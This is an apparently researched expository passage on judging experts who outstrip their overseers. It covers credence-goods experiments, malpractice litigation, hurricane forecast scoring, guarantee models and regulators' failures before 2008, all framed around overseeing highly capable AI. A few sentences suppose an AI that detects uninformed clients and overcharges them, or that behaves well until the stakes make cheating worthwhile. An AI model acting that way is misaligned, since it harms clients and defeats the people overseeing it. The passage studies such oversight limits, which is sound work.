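Precise knowledge is more useful than a vague guess. Kerschbamer and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Hall and colleagues (2019), in which some customers asked the shop to replace the part that had failed and others said they had no idea what was wrong. The second group paid about 40 per cent more. Customers who can name the part are buying an ordinary product and no longer depend on the shop's diagnosis, whereas customers with a vague guess still depend on it and also show the shop how much they don't know.

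Clients might instead warn the expert that someone else will check the advice. In an experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues (2020), an undercover patient told some dentists that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where other dentists gave free advice, and was waiting for a reply. Overtreatment fell only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. Bindra and colleagues (2021) found that telling a German computer shop about an earlier visit to another expert neither lowered the price nor made a successful repair more likely. Shops may reason that a customer who has already paid for one diagnosis will probably accept the next offer. But experts in these markets know that clients can always go elsewhere, so the experiments measure the effect of mentioning a second opinion, which may be much smaller than the effect of being able to get one.

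Information about the shop did help. Kerschbamer and colleagues took the same kind of laptop to 58 shops in Berlin and compared the prices with the shops' online ratings. Shops rated above the median charged €43 on average, and the rest charged €60. This is surprising, because reviewers could rarely tell whether they had paid for unnecessary work. They mostly judged whether the staff were friendly and whether the computer worked afterwards, and shops that did well on those points also tended to charge less. The ratings were useful only where they were genuine. Among reviews that the ratings site Yelp had marked as less reliable, more praise went with higher prices.

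### What happens as the gap widens

These studies show that knowledge can protect clients, but they reveal little about whether that protection declines gradually or fails abruptly as the expertise gap widens. Most compare only two levels of knowledge. The Athens experiment had three types of passenger, but each type lacked different knowledge and was exposed to a different kind of cheating, so its results can't be read as points along a single widening gap.

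In the Texas births, mothers who were nurses or doctors in less relevant specialties had caesarean rates only about 1 percentage point lower than other mothers, although they knew far more medicine than most. The gap reached 4 points only among doctors with the most relevant knowledge. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a patient may have to know almost as much as her obstetrician before her knowledge makes much difference.

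Financial incentives also affected treatment most when patients knew least. Among mothers who weren't doctors, the caesarean rate differed by almost 5 percentage points between hospitals that profited from the operation and hospitals that lost money on it, while among mothers who were doctors it hardly differed. If that pattern holds generally, how an expert is paid matters more when the client understands less.

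Johnson and Rehavi also built a model that does produce a curve. An obstetrician earns an extra profit π from each caesarean and does not know whether a patient is informed. An uninformed patient accepts any recommendation. An informed patient refuses a needless operation, and the further she was from needing it, the worse she thinks of the obstetrician. If p is the chance that the patient is informed, the obstetrician recommends surgery to patients who fall short of needing it by up to (1 − p)π/(2p).

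Suppose that 30 patients in 100 need a caesarean. The other 70 fall short of needing one by amounts spread evenly from 0 to 70, and π is 1 on the same scale.

| Chance that a patient is informed | Needless operations per 100 uninformed patients |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 25% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 9.5 |
| 2% | 24.5 |
| 1% | 49.5 |
| Below 0.7% | 70 (everyone has surgery) |

As long as a fair number of patients are informed, the obstetrician treats all patients almost perfectly. In the bottom rows of the table, the harm roughly doubles each time the number of informed patients halves, until every uninformed patient has the operation.

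The numbers are invented, and the exact curve depends on the model's assumptions. The curve also seems to conflict with the Texas figures, since it implies that even a modest chance of being informed protects a client well. The two may be consistent if general medical training barely improves a patient's chance of recognising a needless caesarean. A doctor who specialises in old age would then be nearly as uninformed about caesareans as a lawyer, despite knowing much more medicine.

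In this model, uninformed patients are protected only because the obstetrician cannot tell them apart from informed ones. The Athens drivers could tell their passengers apart after a single sentence. An AI system that could judge from a short conversation what a client knows would not need to be careful with uninformed clients. If no human could assess its work, the chance of meeting an informed client would be zero, which is beyond the last row of the table and far outside what these field studies measured.

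Such studies would also be harder to run. Johnson and Rehavi used patients who were doctors as their well-informed clients, and no human client could be that well informed if an AI was better than everyone. The laptop experiment needed less expertise, because the researchers had loosened the memory modules themselves and so knew what an honest repair involved. A tester can plant a known fault even when the expert being tested is far more skilled.

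## Can an expert be judged by results when the work itself cannot be judged?

An overseer can sometimes judge an expert by results alone, even an expert far better than any human, but only where clear results arrive often and soon. Hurricane forecasting meets these conditions, but most of medicine does not. American malpractice law lets patients seek damages for negligent care, but it misses most negligence, partly because a bad result rarely shows what caused it.

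Most overseers can't plant a known fault the way the laptop researchers did, so they have to wait for the results. Judging an expert this way works only if the result appears, someone recognises it as bad and traces it to the expert, and a sanction follows. If a surgeon leaves a knee slightly unstable, the problem may take two years to appear, the patient may put it down to age, a physiotherapist may blame skipped exercises, and the surgeon may have retired.

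The expert escapes responsibility for a harmful mistake if any of the four steps fails, so small weaknesses compound. If each step works four times in five, the expert is held responsible for 41 per cent of harmful mistakes, and this falls to 6 per cent if each works half the time. A wider expertise gap mainly makes it harder to recognise the harm and trace it, since both can require some understanding of the work.

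### Where malpractice law relies on other experts

In a malpractice suit, an American patient must prove that the doctor had a duty to treat them and fell short of professional standards, that this caused an injury, and that a court can compensate the injury (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*). A bad result alone is therefore not enough. Jurors are not doctors, so they usually need another doctor to tell them what the standards were and whether the lapse caused the harm.

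Courts have traditionally defined the standard of care by what other doctors do. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025) quotes the usual wording, which refers to "the customary and proper methods of diagnosis or treatment". In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law many courts follow, approved a less rigid version, which defines reasonable care as the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians would regard as competent. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) explains that juries may now sometimes override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards, though they still have to learn from experts what those standards are.

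Many states require an expert even before the case begins. In Delaware, for example, a patient who sues must file a statement from a medical professional that the claim has merit. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in January 2026 that this requirement does not apply in federal courts (SCOTUSblog, *Berk v. Choy*, 2026), but it still applies in Delaware's own courts.

Custom is a poor standard for judging an expert who is ahead of the profession. Healthcare Economist's *Malpractice Public Policy* (2026) summarises research on vaginal births after an earlier caesarean, a practice on which official American guidance changed during the 1990s. Doctors whom courts judged by national custom were slower to adopt innovations that were not yet customary, and quicker to adopt them once they were. An AI system that outperformed every doctor would often be right to depart from custom, but a court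 that judged it by custom would count the departure against it. If most hospitals later adopted the same system, its practices would become the custom, and an error it made everywhere would meet the standard.

### How much negligence the courts catch

The Harvard Medical Practice Study measured how often negligence leads to a claim. Doctors reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 to find injuries caused by negligent care, because starting from lawsuits would have left out every patient who never sued. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, then matched these records with the state's malpractice claims. Of 280 patients injured by negligence, eight had filed a claim. Adjusted for how the researchers drew the sample, the rate was about 1.5 per cent.

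Across the state there were about 27,000 negligent injuries and 3,600 claims, or one claim for every 7.6 injuries. Even that ratio overstates how often negligent injuries led to claims, because the reviewers had found no negligent injury in most of the sampled cases that led to claims. Many patients can't tell negligence from bad luck, and *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* notes that some may sue just to find out which it was.

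Courts and insurers do better with the claims that reach them. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) reports a review of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers, in which specialists judged whether a medical error had caused the injury. Patients received money in 73 per cent of the claims that involved an error and in 28 per cent of those that involved an injury but no error. The share of paid claims rose with the strength of the evidence, as the table shows.

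| Reviewer's view of whether an error caused the injury | Claims paid |
|---|---|
| Little or no evidence | 19% |
| Slight to modest evidence | 32% |
| Close call, probably not | 52% |
| Close call, probably yes | 61% |
| Moderate to strong evidence | 72% |
| Virtually certain | 84% |

As the evidence gets weaker, the patient's chance of success falls gradually to about even and then lower. The match between the reviewers' judgements and the outcomes may look better than it was, because the reviewers could see in the files which claims had succeeded, and this may have influenced them.

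The reviewers also disagreed, although they were trained doctors who spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file. Studdert and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of reviewers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs scored 0.80 on surgical claims but only 0.42 on missed or delayed diagnoses. A missed diagnosis leaves less visible evidence than a surgical error, and reviewers have to decide what a competent doctor would have thought at the time. If specialists struggle to agree on this about their own colleagues, they would find it even harder with an AI system that reasons better than they do.

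Together, the two studies imply that roughly one negligent injury in 90 led to a payment. The estimate is crude, since the studies cover different places and years and the first rests on only eight claims. But it suggests that the patients who are paid would have to receive about 90 times their losses, on average, for the expected payment to match the harm. Lawyers, experts and courts also cost another 54 cents for every dollar that patients received.

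Guts and Growth's *Fewer Malpractice Cases Per National Practioner Data Bank* (2022) quotes a finding by Studdert and the lawyer Mark Hall that paid malpractice claims against American doctors fell by 75 per cent in 20 years. Hospitals' greater openness about mistakes and laws that restrict lawsuits may have contributed, so the fall doesn't show that doctors now make fewer mistakes.

### Whether the threat of a lawsuit improves care

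Even rare lawsuits might make doctors more careful. Researchers can test this in the US Military Health System, where similar patients differ in whether they can sue. Active-duty service members cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue if a civilian hospital treats them. Their relatives can sue in either place. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this rule to study the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013.

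Frakes and Gruber compared service members treated on and off base, and made the same comparison among relatives to account for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and service members' care moved to places where they could sue. Patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less hospital care and 22 per cent fewer diagnostic tests. As far as the data could show, they were no more likely to die or return to hospital. Military doctors mostly earn salaries and their patients are unusually healthy, so the effect may differ elsewhere.

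The extra tests probably protected doctors more than patients. A doctor who fears a lawsuit wants a record that will look careful to a court, and ordering a needless scan is an easy way to get one. An expert far more skilled than the court could presumably produce an even more convincing record.

Most other research also finds little benefit from liability. Most of the studies reviewed in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) found no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. Courtemanche and Garuccio's newer review, which the Kentucky Hospital Association funded, covers more than 100 results and concludes that limits on damages for pain and suffering generally did not harm patients. But one study found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after states introduced such limits, and Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent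 Effect of Tort Law*, found more non-fatal safety failures in hospitals.

These studies may understate the effect of liability. Most compare somewhat stronger liability with somewhat weaker liability, and doctors can't respond to a difference they are unaware of. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published with the 2020 review, points out that doctors hardly notice such differences.

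Changing the standard of care seems to matter more than changing the size of the penalty. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?*, studied states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and began judging them by national custom. Quality improved where the new standard was more demanding, and Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the gains came in areas where care had been poor. The national standard could draw on what doctors elsewhere had already learned about better care, but no one could write such a standard for an AI system that was more capable than every doctor.

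### Forecasting hurricanes

Judging experts by their results works far better for hurricane forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center predicts each storm's position and wind speed over the next five days. Within days, anyone can compare the forecast with what happened. The error in position is a distance on a map, and people can measure it without knowing how the forecaster made the prediction.

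By this measure, an AI model has overtaken the specialists at predicting storms' paths. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported scores for Atlantic and Pacific storms up to 6 September. Google DeepMind's model was more accurate on paths than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent at five days. It had also led at most time ranges the year before. On storm strength it only matched the official forecasts, and HCCA, an adaptive blend of several models, did better than both.

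DeepMind's model proved useful again in October, when Hurricane Isaias approached the United States. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reported that conventional models at first predicted the storm would move towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted from the start that it would move towards the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

Scientists can't fully explain why DeepMind's model is so accurate. Forecasters used to think that predicting a storm's strength required very detailed data, but the model divides the world into squares 28 kilometres wide, about 100 times coarser than traditional models. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls its accuracy at that scale an open research question. The Hurricane Center relies on the model anyway, and this year added it to some of the blends it uses to predict storms' paths and strength, according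 to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

Scoring also exposes bad models. The European weather agency's AI model predicted storms' paths well in 2025 but was worse at predicting their strength than a simple estimate from past climate. Its developers knew that it predicted storms that were too weak, and in August 2026 they introduced a correction that cut the error by two thirds in tests on the previous year's storms. Nobody needed a better forecaster to discover the problem, because the predictions could be compared with the actual storms.

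Storm forecasting is easier to judge by results than most expert work. Each storm produces many predictions, so luck soon averages out. Results are public and arrive within days, before the forecaster has changed much. Rival models predict the same storms, so nobody can gain by choosing easy ones, and the forecaster can't influence what the storm does. If patients judge a surgeon by survival rates, however, the surgeon can improve those rates by turning away the sickest patients. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite surveys in which doctors report avoiding risky procedures for fear of lawsuits.

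Forecasts also avoid the credence-good problem. A forecast doesn't change a hurricane's path, so the path shows whether the forecast was right. A patient who has a knee operation might have recovered without it, so judging the operation by results requires comparing many similar patients who did and did not have it, ideally assigned at random.

Even here, a score can leave out something people need. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the lowest average error, but its predictions jumped from one run to the next, while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the scores, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Officials deciding whether to evacuate an island need a steady forecast, and the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to provide one. Its specialists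 also study aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's current structure, and decide which models to trust when they disagree.

The widening gap between the model and the specialists has not weakened this remedy, because anyone could score a forecaster ten times as good in the same way. But we should not expect outcome review to work as well in fields where results are slow, rare or open to dispute.

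### Harm that comes late or only once

The claims that Studdert and colleagues studied closed an average of five years after the injury. At that pace, a court closing a case in December 2026 would be ruling on work from December 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Damages could still compensate the victim, but an AI model that did the work would be long out of use, and its successors might have quite different faults.

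The risk of rare disasters is even harder to judge by results, because a clean record is weak evidence of safety until it is very long. Suppose one AI system causes a disaster once in 1,000 tasks and a safer one does so once in 10,000. The table shows how likely each is to have a clean record if the tasks are independent.

| Tasks completed | Clean record if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | Clean record if the risk is 1 in 10,000 |
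|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% | 37% |

After 100 tasks the two systems look almost the same. An overseer needs about 3,000 clean tasks to be fairly sure that a system is not the more dangerous one. A busy AI system might complete that many in a day, so it could build up a record much sooner than a surgeon. But this figure holds only if the 3,000 tasks resemble the one that matters. If a flaw appears only in an unusual situation, no number of ordinary tasks will reveal it. Nor will ordinary tasks expose an expert who behaves well until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

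Some harms leave nobody able to learn from them. If a single failure could kill millions of people, the overseer needs to know about the danger before there are any results to judge.

### Experts who cannot pay

Sanctions also stop working when the harm is larger than the expert's assets. Lawyers call such an expert judgment-proof. For example, a company with assets of $10 million might have an AI system with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $100,000, because it can't lose more than it has. A safeguard that removed the risk for $1 million a year would prevent $10 million of expected damage, but it would save the company only a tenth of its price. Larger fines wouldn't change this, because the company couldn't pay them.

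Insurance can help, because an insurer has more money to cover losses and will charge more for riskier work. The insurer then becomes another overseer and must be able to judge the risk. Many insurers would rather not take it on. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) reports that since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI to general liability policies. By spring, several of the largest had filed to use these or similar clauses. Specialist AI policies generally cover only about $10 million to $25 million per risk. One worry for insurers is that a fault in a widely used model could produce claims from many customers at once.

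### A guarantee that stops working at a threshold

Andreas Bauer writes mainly about what happens to guarantees when AI systems both do expert work and check it. He has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a compliance advisory firm and is writing a book on it for practitioners. Many of the numbers in his model are assumptions, but its logic shows how a smooth decline in what people can prove might end in an abrupt failure.

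Some law firms that use AI still have staff who can rescue a job when the AI fails, while others just pass on its output. A client can't tell which kind of firm they are hiring. A firm could show its confidence by promising to pay a fixed sum if the work fails. This promise costs a skilled firm less because its work fails less often.

The value of the firm's promise to pay for a failure depends on the client's chance of proving that failure. If the client's loss is v and the chance of proving it is θ, the firm must promise to pay at least v/θ to make up for the failures that nobody can prove. With a loss of $100,000 and an 85 per cent chance of proof, that is about $118,000.

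The firm cannot credibly promise more than its assets and insurance would cover, and courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment. Bauer estimates that American courts enforce little more than the actual loss, while English courts might accept between 1.2 and 4 times the loss. The guarantee works only if v/θ is below both what the firm can cover and what courts will enforce. These two limits and the chance of proof are the three ceilings in the title.

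The chance of proof falls if the client checks the work with an AI system that has the same blind spots as the one that did it. Let κ be the share of failures that come from errors common to many AI systems, and ξ the chance that the client's reviewer misses such an error because it shares the blind spot. The reviewer then misses a share ξκ of the failures, and the chance of proof falls from its initial value θ₀ to θ₀(1 − ξκ). Bauer expects κ to rise as AI improves, because the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that many models share.

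The table uses a loss of $100,000, a starting chance of proof of 85 per cent and a limit of twice the loss.

| Failures hidden by shared blind spots | Chance of proving a failure | Promise needed | Within the $200,000 limit? | Average payout per failure from a $200,000 promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | $118,000 | Yes | $170,000 |
| 20% | 68% | $147,000 | Yes | $136,000 |
| 40% | 51% | $196,000 | Yes | $102,000 |
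| 42% | 49% | $203,000 | No | $99,000 |
| 60% | 34% | $294,000 | No | $68,000 |

The chance of proof falls steadily as shared blind spots hide more failures, but the guarantee fails once they hide more than 41 per cent. In the worst case, where every remaining error is a common one (κ = 1), this happens when ξ passes 0.41. Clients can then no longer identify the skilled firms, so those firms lose their reason to keep staff who can work without the AI. Bauer's model treats that choice as all or nothing, so the skill disappears.

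The last column suggests that the failure may be less abrupt in practice. Just past the threshold, a client with the largest possible guarantee still recovers 99 per cent of the loss on average. The guarantee collapses only if clients insist on full compensation, as Bauer assumes, and would decline gradually for clients willing to accept less. Bauer's assumption looks too strict, because it implies that no such guarantee could work under American law even with perfectly independent reviewers.

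The threshold also depends heavily on the limit on what the firm can promise. If the firm can promise five times the loss, the guarantee holds until shared blind spots hide 76 per cent of failures, but if it can promise only 1.2 times the loss, the guarantee fails at 2 per cent. Better record-keeping has limited benefit, because a reviewer that missed half the failures would require a promise of twice the loss even if every other obstacle to proof disappeared. An independent reviewer would solve that problem. Bauer exempts work that a mechanical check can settle, such as a formal proof.

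A guarantee can also fail because the firm can't back it, even if the AI and the reviewer stay the same. One of Bauer's examples is a legal matter worth 10 million, handled by a firm insured for 20 million. With a fully independent reviewer and an 80 per cent chance of proof, the firm must promise 12.5 million, which its insurance covers. If the insurer excludes AI, the firm can pledge only its own money, which Bauer assumes is 3 million, and the client has to do without the guarantee.

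## What happened when bank regulators no longer understood the banks?

Clients who can neither judge an expert nor rely on a guarantee may leave the checking to a government regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, bank regulators in America and Europe came to depend on the banks' own estimates of risk and on rating agencies that the banks paid. Some regulators did not understand the dangers, but others understood them fairly well and did too little, so a lack of understanding explains only part of what went wrong.

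### How risky mortgages became highly rated bonds

From about 2004, American lenders offered many mortgages to people whose income or credit history would normally have ruled them out. Lenders expected these subprime borrowers to refinance within a few years, once their homes had risen in value.

Banks bundled thousands of such loans into mortgage securities and sold investors the right to the repayments. They divided each bundle into slices. The lowest slice bears the first losses, and the top slice loses money only after losses have used up every slice below it. The top slice can therefore be fairly safe even when many of the loans are risky.

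The lower slices paid more interest but were hard to sell, so banks bundled those from many mortgage securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which they divided into slices again. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, concluded that this once obscure product had transformed the mortgage market. Much of a CDO could receive a high rating, even though it was made of slices that cautious investors had turned down.

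Suppose a CDO holds ten of these lower slices, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, and its top part loses money only if at least four fail. If the slices fail independently, the top part has a 1.3 per cent chance of losing money. If a national fall in house prices would make them all fail together, the chance is 10 per cent. The top part's safety therefore depends heavily on whether the slices will fail together, which nobody can learn by looking at the loans one at a time.

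Most investors left this judgement to three rating agencies. One of them, Moody's, gave its highest rating, triple-A, to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, or more than 30 every working day, according to figures from a Commission hearing in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. Only four American companies held that rating at the time of the hearing. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the $869 billion of mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

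The banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings, an arrangement that would also compromise outside auditors for AI companies. Froeba (2010), a former Moody's executive, told the Commission about a manager who had quadrupled the agency's share of this market. According to press accounts, the manager had replaced nearly all the analysts with people willing to use a new rating method. Witt (2010), another former Moody's manager, offered the more innocent explanation that the agency and almost every other major participant had failed to grasp the size of the housing bubble. Both accounts can be true, since an agency that dismisses its doubters is more likely to make the same mistake as everyone else. In 2008, government examiners found that none of the three agencies had comprehensive written procedures for rating these products, HousingWire reported.

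### Letting banks measure their own risk

A bank's capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. Regulators require a minimum amount. Under Basel II, an international agreement from 2004, large banks could use their own models to estimate how risky each asset was. An asset with a lower estimated risk received a lower risk weight, and the bank needed less capital to hold it.

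The table shows what this means for four versions of a bank with $100 billion of assets. Each must hold capital equal to 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, and all four comply.

| Average risk weight in the bank's models | Capital needed | Assets per dollar of capital | Fall in asset values that wipes out the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion | $10 | 10% |
| 50% | $5 billion | $20 | 5% |
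| 30% | $3 billion | $33 | 3% |
| 20% | $2 billion | $50 | 2% |

A regulator who cannot check the models cannot tell whether the bank in the last row owns very safe assets or uses models that greatly understate its risk. *The Sub-prime Crisis*, a 2008 conference paper, reports that British regulators allowed the mortgage lender Northern Rock to use its own risk ratings shortly before the crisis, knowing that this would sharply reduce its capital. Northern Rock suffered a run in September 2007.

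*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used German loan records to test whether banks took advantage of this freedom. German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for a time some loans fell under the banks' models while others still had fixed risk weights. This let the researchers compare the two groups under the same economic conditions.

Behn and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that the banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. If a model predicted 10 defaults among 1,000 loans, an error of that size would mean that 15 to 20 would actually default. Loans made under the models had lower risk weights than the other loans, yet they defaulted more often and lost more money.

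The crisis raised defaults among all kinds of borrowers, so it does not explain why the loans under the models did worse than the rest. Honest error also fits the evidence poorly. Banks charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safer, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the extra risk. They also understated risk more when they had more to gain. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that banks' total credit risk rose after the reform, the opposite of what regulators had intended. The banks took advantage of a supervisor who could not check their figures, as the Athens taxi drivers did with passengers who did not know the fares.

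### A supervisor that saw the danger

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, created a voluntary programme under which it supervised five large investment banks. Banks that joined could calculate their capital with their own models, and membership also satisfied a European rule requiring one supervisor for the whole company. The law professor John Coffee told the Senate that the SEC had simply deferred to those models, and Coffee (2009) called the result self-regulation.

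Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five, collapsed within a week in March 2008. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2008) found that the bank had met its capital requirement throughout, according to the bank's own data. In early March it had about $21 billion in cash and easily sold assets, and the SEC required only $5 billion. It also had about $33 of assets for each dollar of capital, a ratio on which the programme set no limit.

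The SEC had about 25 people working on the programme, and teams of three monitored each bank. They knew that Bear Stearns had been accumulating mortgage securities for years and sometimes exceeded its own limits. They also knew that its risk managers were short of staff, had lacked expertise in mortgage securities and had not properly reviewed the bank's mortgage models. In 2006, while examining trouble at a subsidiary, they identified the kinds of risk that would become the subprime crisis within a year.

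The SEC's supervisors did not make the bank reduce its mortgage holdings. Albert Kyle, a finance professor who served as the inspector general's outside expert, also found no sign that they had pressed it to raise capital before March 2008. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, they acted as though they had no mandate to do so while the bank's capital ratio stayed above 10 per cent. The bank calculated that ratio with its own models, and meeting the formal requirement became a reason for the supervisors not to act on what they had seen.

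In other respects, Bear Stearns did know more than the SEC, its supervisor. The SEC's test of whether a bank had enough cash assumed that lenders would always lend against good collateral. Bear Stearns had doubted this since at least November 2006 and had tried to arrange such loans in advance. In the crisis, lenders refused to lend even against government-agency bonds worth more than the loan. The bank's traders and risk managers also used different models, and the bank used one standard measure of risk more for reports to the SEC than for its own decisions. A supervisor who understood those reports perfectly would still not have known how much risk the traders believed they were taking.

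The inspector general did not try to determine why the bank collapsed, so better supervision might not have prevented it. SEC staff replied that the bank's planning for bad scenarios was in line with industry practice, and that the whole sector had failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, closed the programme in September 2008 and said that voluntary regulation "does not work", according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*.

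### A supervisor that did not look

The insurance group AIG failed six months after Bear Stearns. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products had sold credit default swaps, which are promises to compensate the buyer if a bond or loan defaults. By December 2005 the subsidiary had about $80 billion of these commitments on CDOs. It stopped selling new ones because mortgage lenders were becoming careless, but it kept the old ones. Lewis (2010), an AIG executive, explained that the company had expected those to perform well and had underestimated how bad things could get.

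AIG's federal supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), an agency for savings banks, because AIG had opened a savings bank in 2000. That bank held $1.1 billion of the group's $1 trillion in assets. In July 2007 the OTS briefly examined the swaps, concluded that their risk was too small to measure, and put off a fuller review. A week later the investment bank Goldman Sachs made its first demand that AIG post collateral for them. The fuller review began in September 2008, ten days before AIG asked for a rescue, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*. John Reich, who had directed the OTS, compared its position to "a gnat on an elephant" and told the Commission that in September 2008 he still had "no clue" how large the liability was.

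Yet outsiders had enough expertise to see the danger. AIG described the swaps and gave their total amount in its annual reports. In August 2008 an analyst at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, listed six threats to AIG's finances, and four days later Goldman Sachs published a warning to its clients that made many of the same points. That same month, the OTS told the Federal Reserve that it was generally comfortable with AIG's position. By then it was too late to undo swaps that AIG had sold years before.

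The OTS argued that it had lacked jurisdiction. Michael Finn told a congressional panel that the law gave the agency authority over AIG mainly to protect AIG's small savings bank, and that credit default swaps were unregulated (*Statement of Michael E. Finn*, 2010). This defence is less convincing because the OTS had campaigned for European governments to recognise it as the supervisor of the whole group, and had promised continuous reviews of AIG and its subsidiaries. Consumer Watchdog reported that the agency's acting director later conceded it should have taken an entirely different approach in 2004.

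Gaps in jurisdiction did matter for other regulators. Congress had deregulated these swaps in 2000, which prevented state insurance regulators from treating them as insurance. If they had been able to, AIG would have had to set money aside for possible claims, and regulators could have enforced that without understanding CDOs.

### Bad assets that a buyer cannot find

Even complete information might not have been enough to judge some of these products. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) showed that a seller can hide bad assets so well that finding them would take an impractical amount of computing.

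Suppose a seller has 1,000 pools of mortgages and knows which 100 are bad. The seller divides them into 100 securities of ten pools each, and a security fails if at least four of its pools are bad. About one security fails if the seller distributes the pools at random, but 25 fail if the seller puts four bad pools into each of 25 securities. A buyer who knows that one pool in ten is bad may still be unable to tell which securities to avoid.

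When each pool appears in several securities, the rigged securities share pools with one another more often than they would by chance. The buyer has all the evidence of the trick but still has to find the suspicious group. Checking every possible group of 30 among 1,000 securities would mean examining a 58-digit number of groups. Faster methods exist for many such searches, but the result assumes that none is fast enough for this one, which computer scientists call the densest subgraph problem.

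Economists had generally thought that derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) reduce the harm from hidden information, because a seller can keep the part of an asset whose value depends on private knowledge and sell the rest. Arora and colleagues concluded that derivatives can instead make the harm worse when buyers are limited in how much they can compute. These buyers face the same gap in reasoning as the greedy doctor's patient.

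The proof shows that such fraud is possible, not that it caused the crisis. A general fall in house prices damages honest and rigged securities alike. The buyer can also avoid the search by insisting that a lottery assign pools to securities. The buyer then has to check that the lottery was fair, but does not have to detect bad pools.

### Whether better understanding would have prevented the crisis

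The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that regulators had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it", but also that several agencies lacked "a clear grasp" of the system they oversaw. The SEC's treatment of Bear Stearns is more an example of unused power, while the Office of Thrift Supervision's treatment of AIG is more an example of poor understanding.

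The two causes also reinforce each other. A supervisor who suspects that a profitable bank's model is wrong, but cannot prove it, is in a weak position to order the bank to change course. Giving that order is even harder when politicians and colleagues believe, as many did before 2008, that banks have every reason to protect themselves, so even an able and well-informed supervisor may hesitate.

Regulators and banks also made the same mistake. In 2007 the International Monetary Fund, which monitors the world's financial system, judged that most investors in subprime securities would avoid losses even if house prices fell further than ever before. *The Sub-prime Crisis* points out that the IMF was relying on tests that investment banks had carried out. A regulator who had mastered the banks' methods might have made this mistake too, so independence would have helped more in this case than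 extra training.

Only six of the ten commissioners endorsed the majority report. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas listed ten essential causes, starting with a credit bubble they linked to global capital flows. They accused the majority of telling a story about bad events without separating important causes from minor ones. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) quoted them as saying, "When everything is important, nothing is." Peter Wallison, the fourth dissenter, blamed the government's long campaign to increase home ownership and saw no evidence that credit default swaps had contributed significantly. In RealClearMarkets' *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (2011), he repeated the charge that the majority had produced a narrative but no coherent explanation.

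If Wallison is right, regulators who understood derivatives perfectly would have made little difference. The majority replied that government-backed mortgage companies had contributed to the crisis but were not its main cause, and that borrowers with similar credit scores defaulted far less often on those companies' loans than on loans that other firms had turned into securities. One crisis with so many possible causes cannot show how much regulators' understanding matters. The German study is better evidence because it compares loans that differed in how regulators measured their risk.

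### When the risk was simple

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had taken a risk that every banking student learns about. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond paying 1.5 per cent a year, for example, loses about 24 per cent of its value if similar new bonds start paying 4.5 per cent. Many customers had more money in the bank than deposit insurance covered, and they rushed to withdraw it when they learned of the losses.

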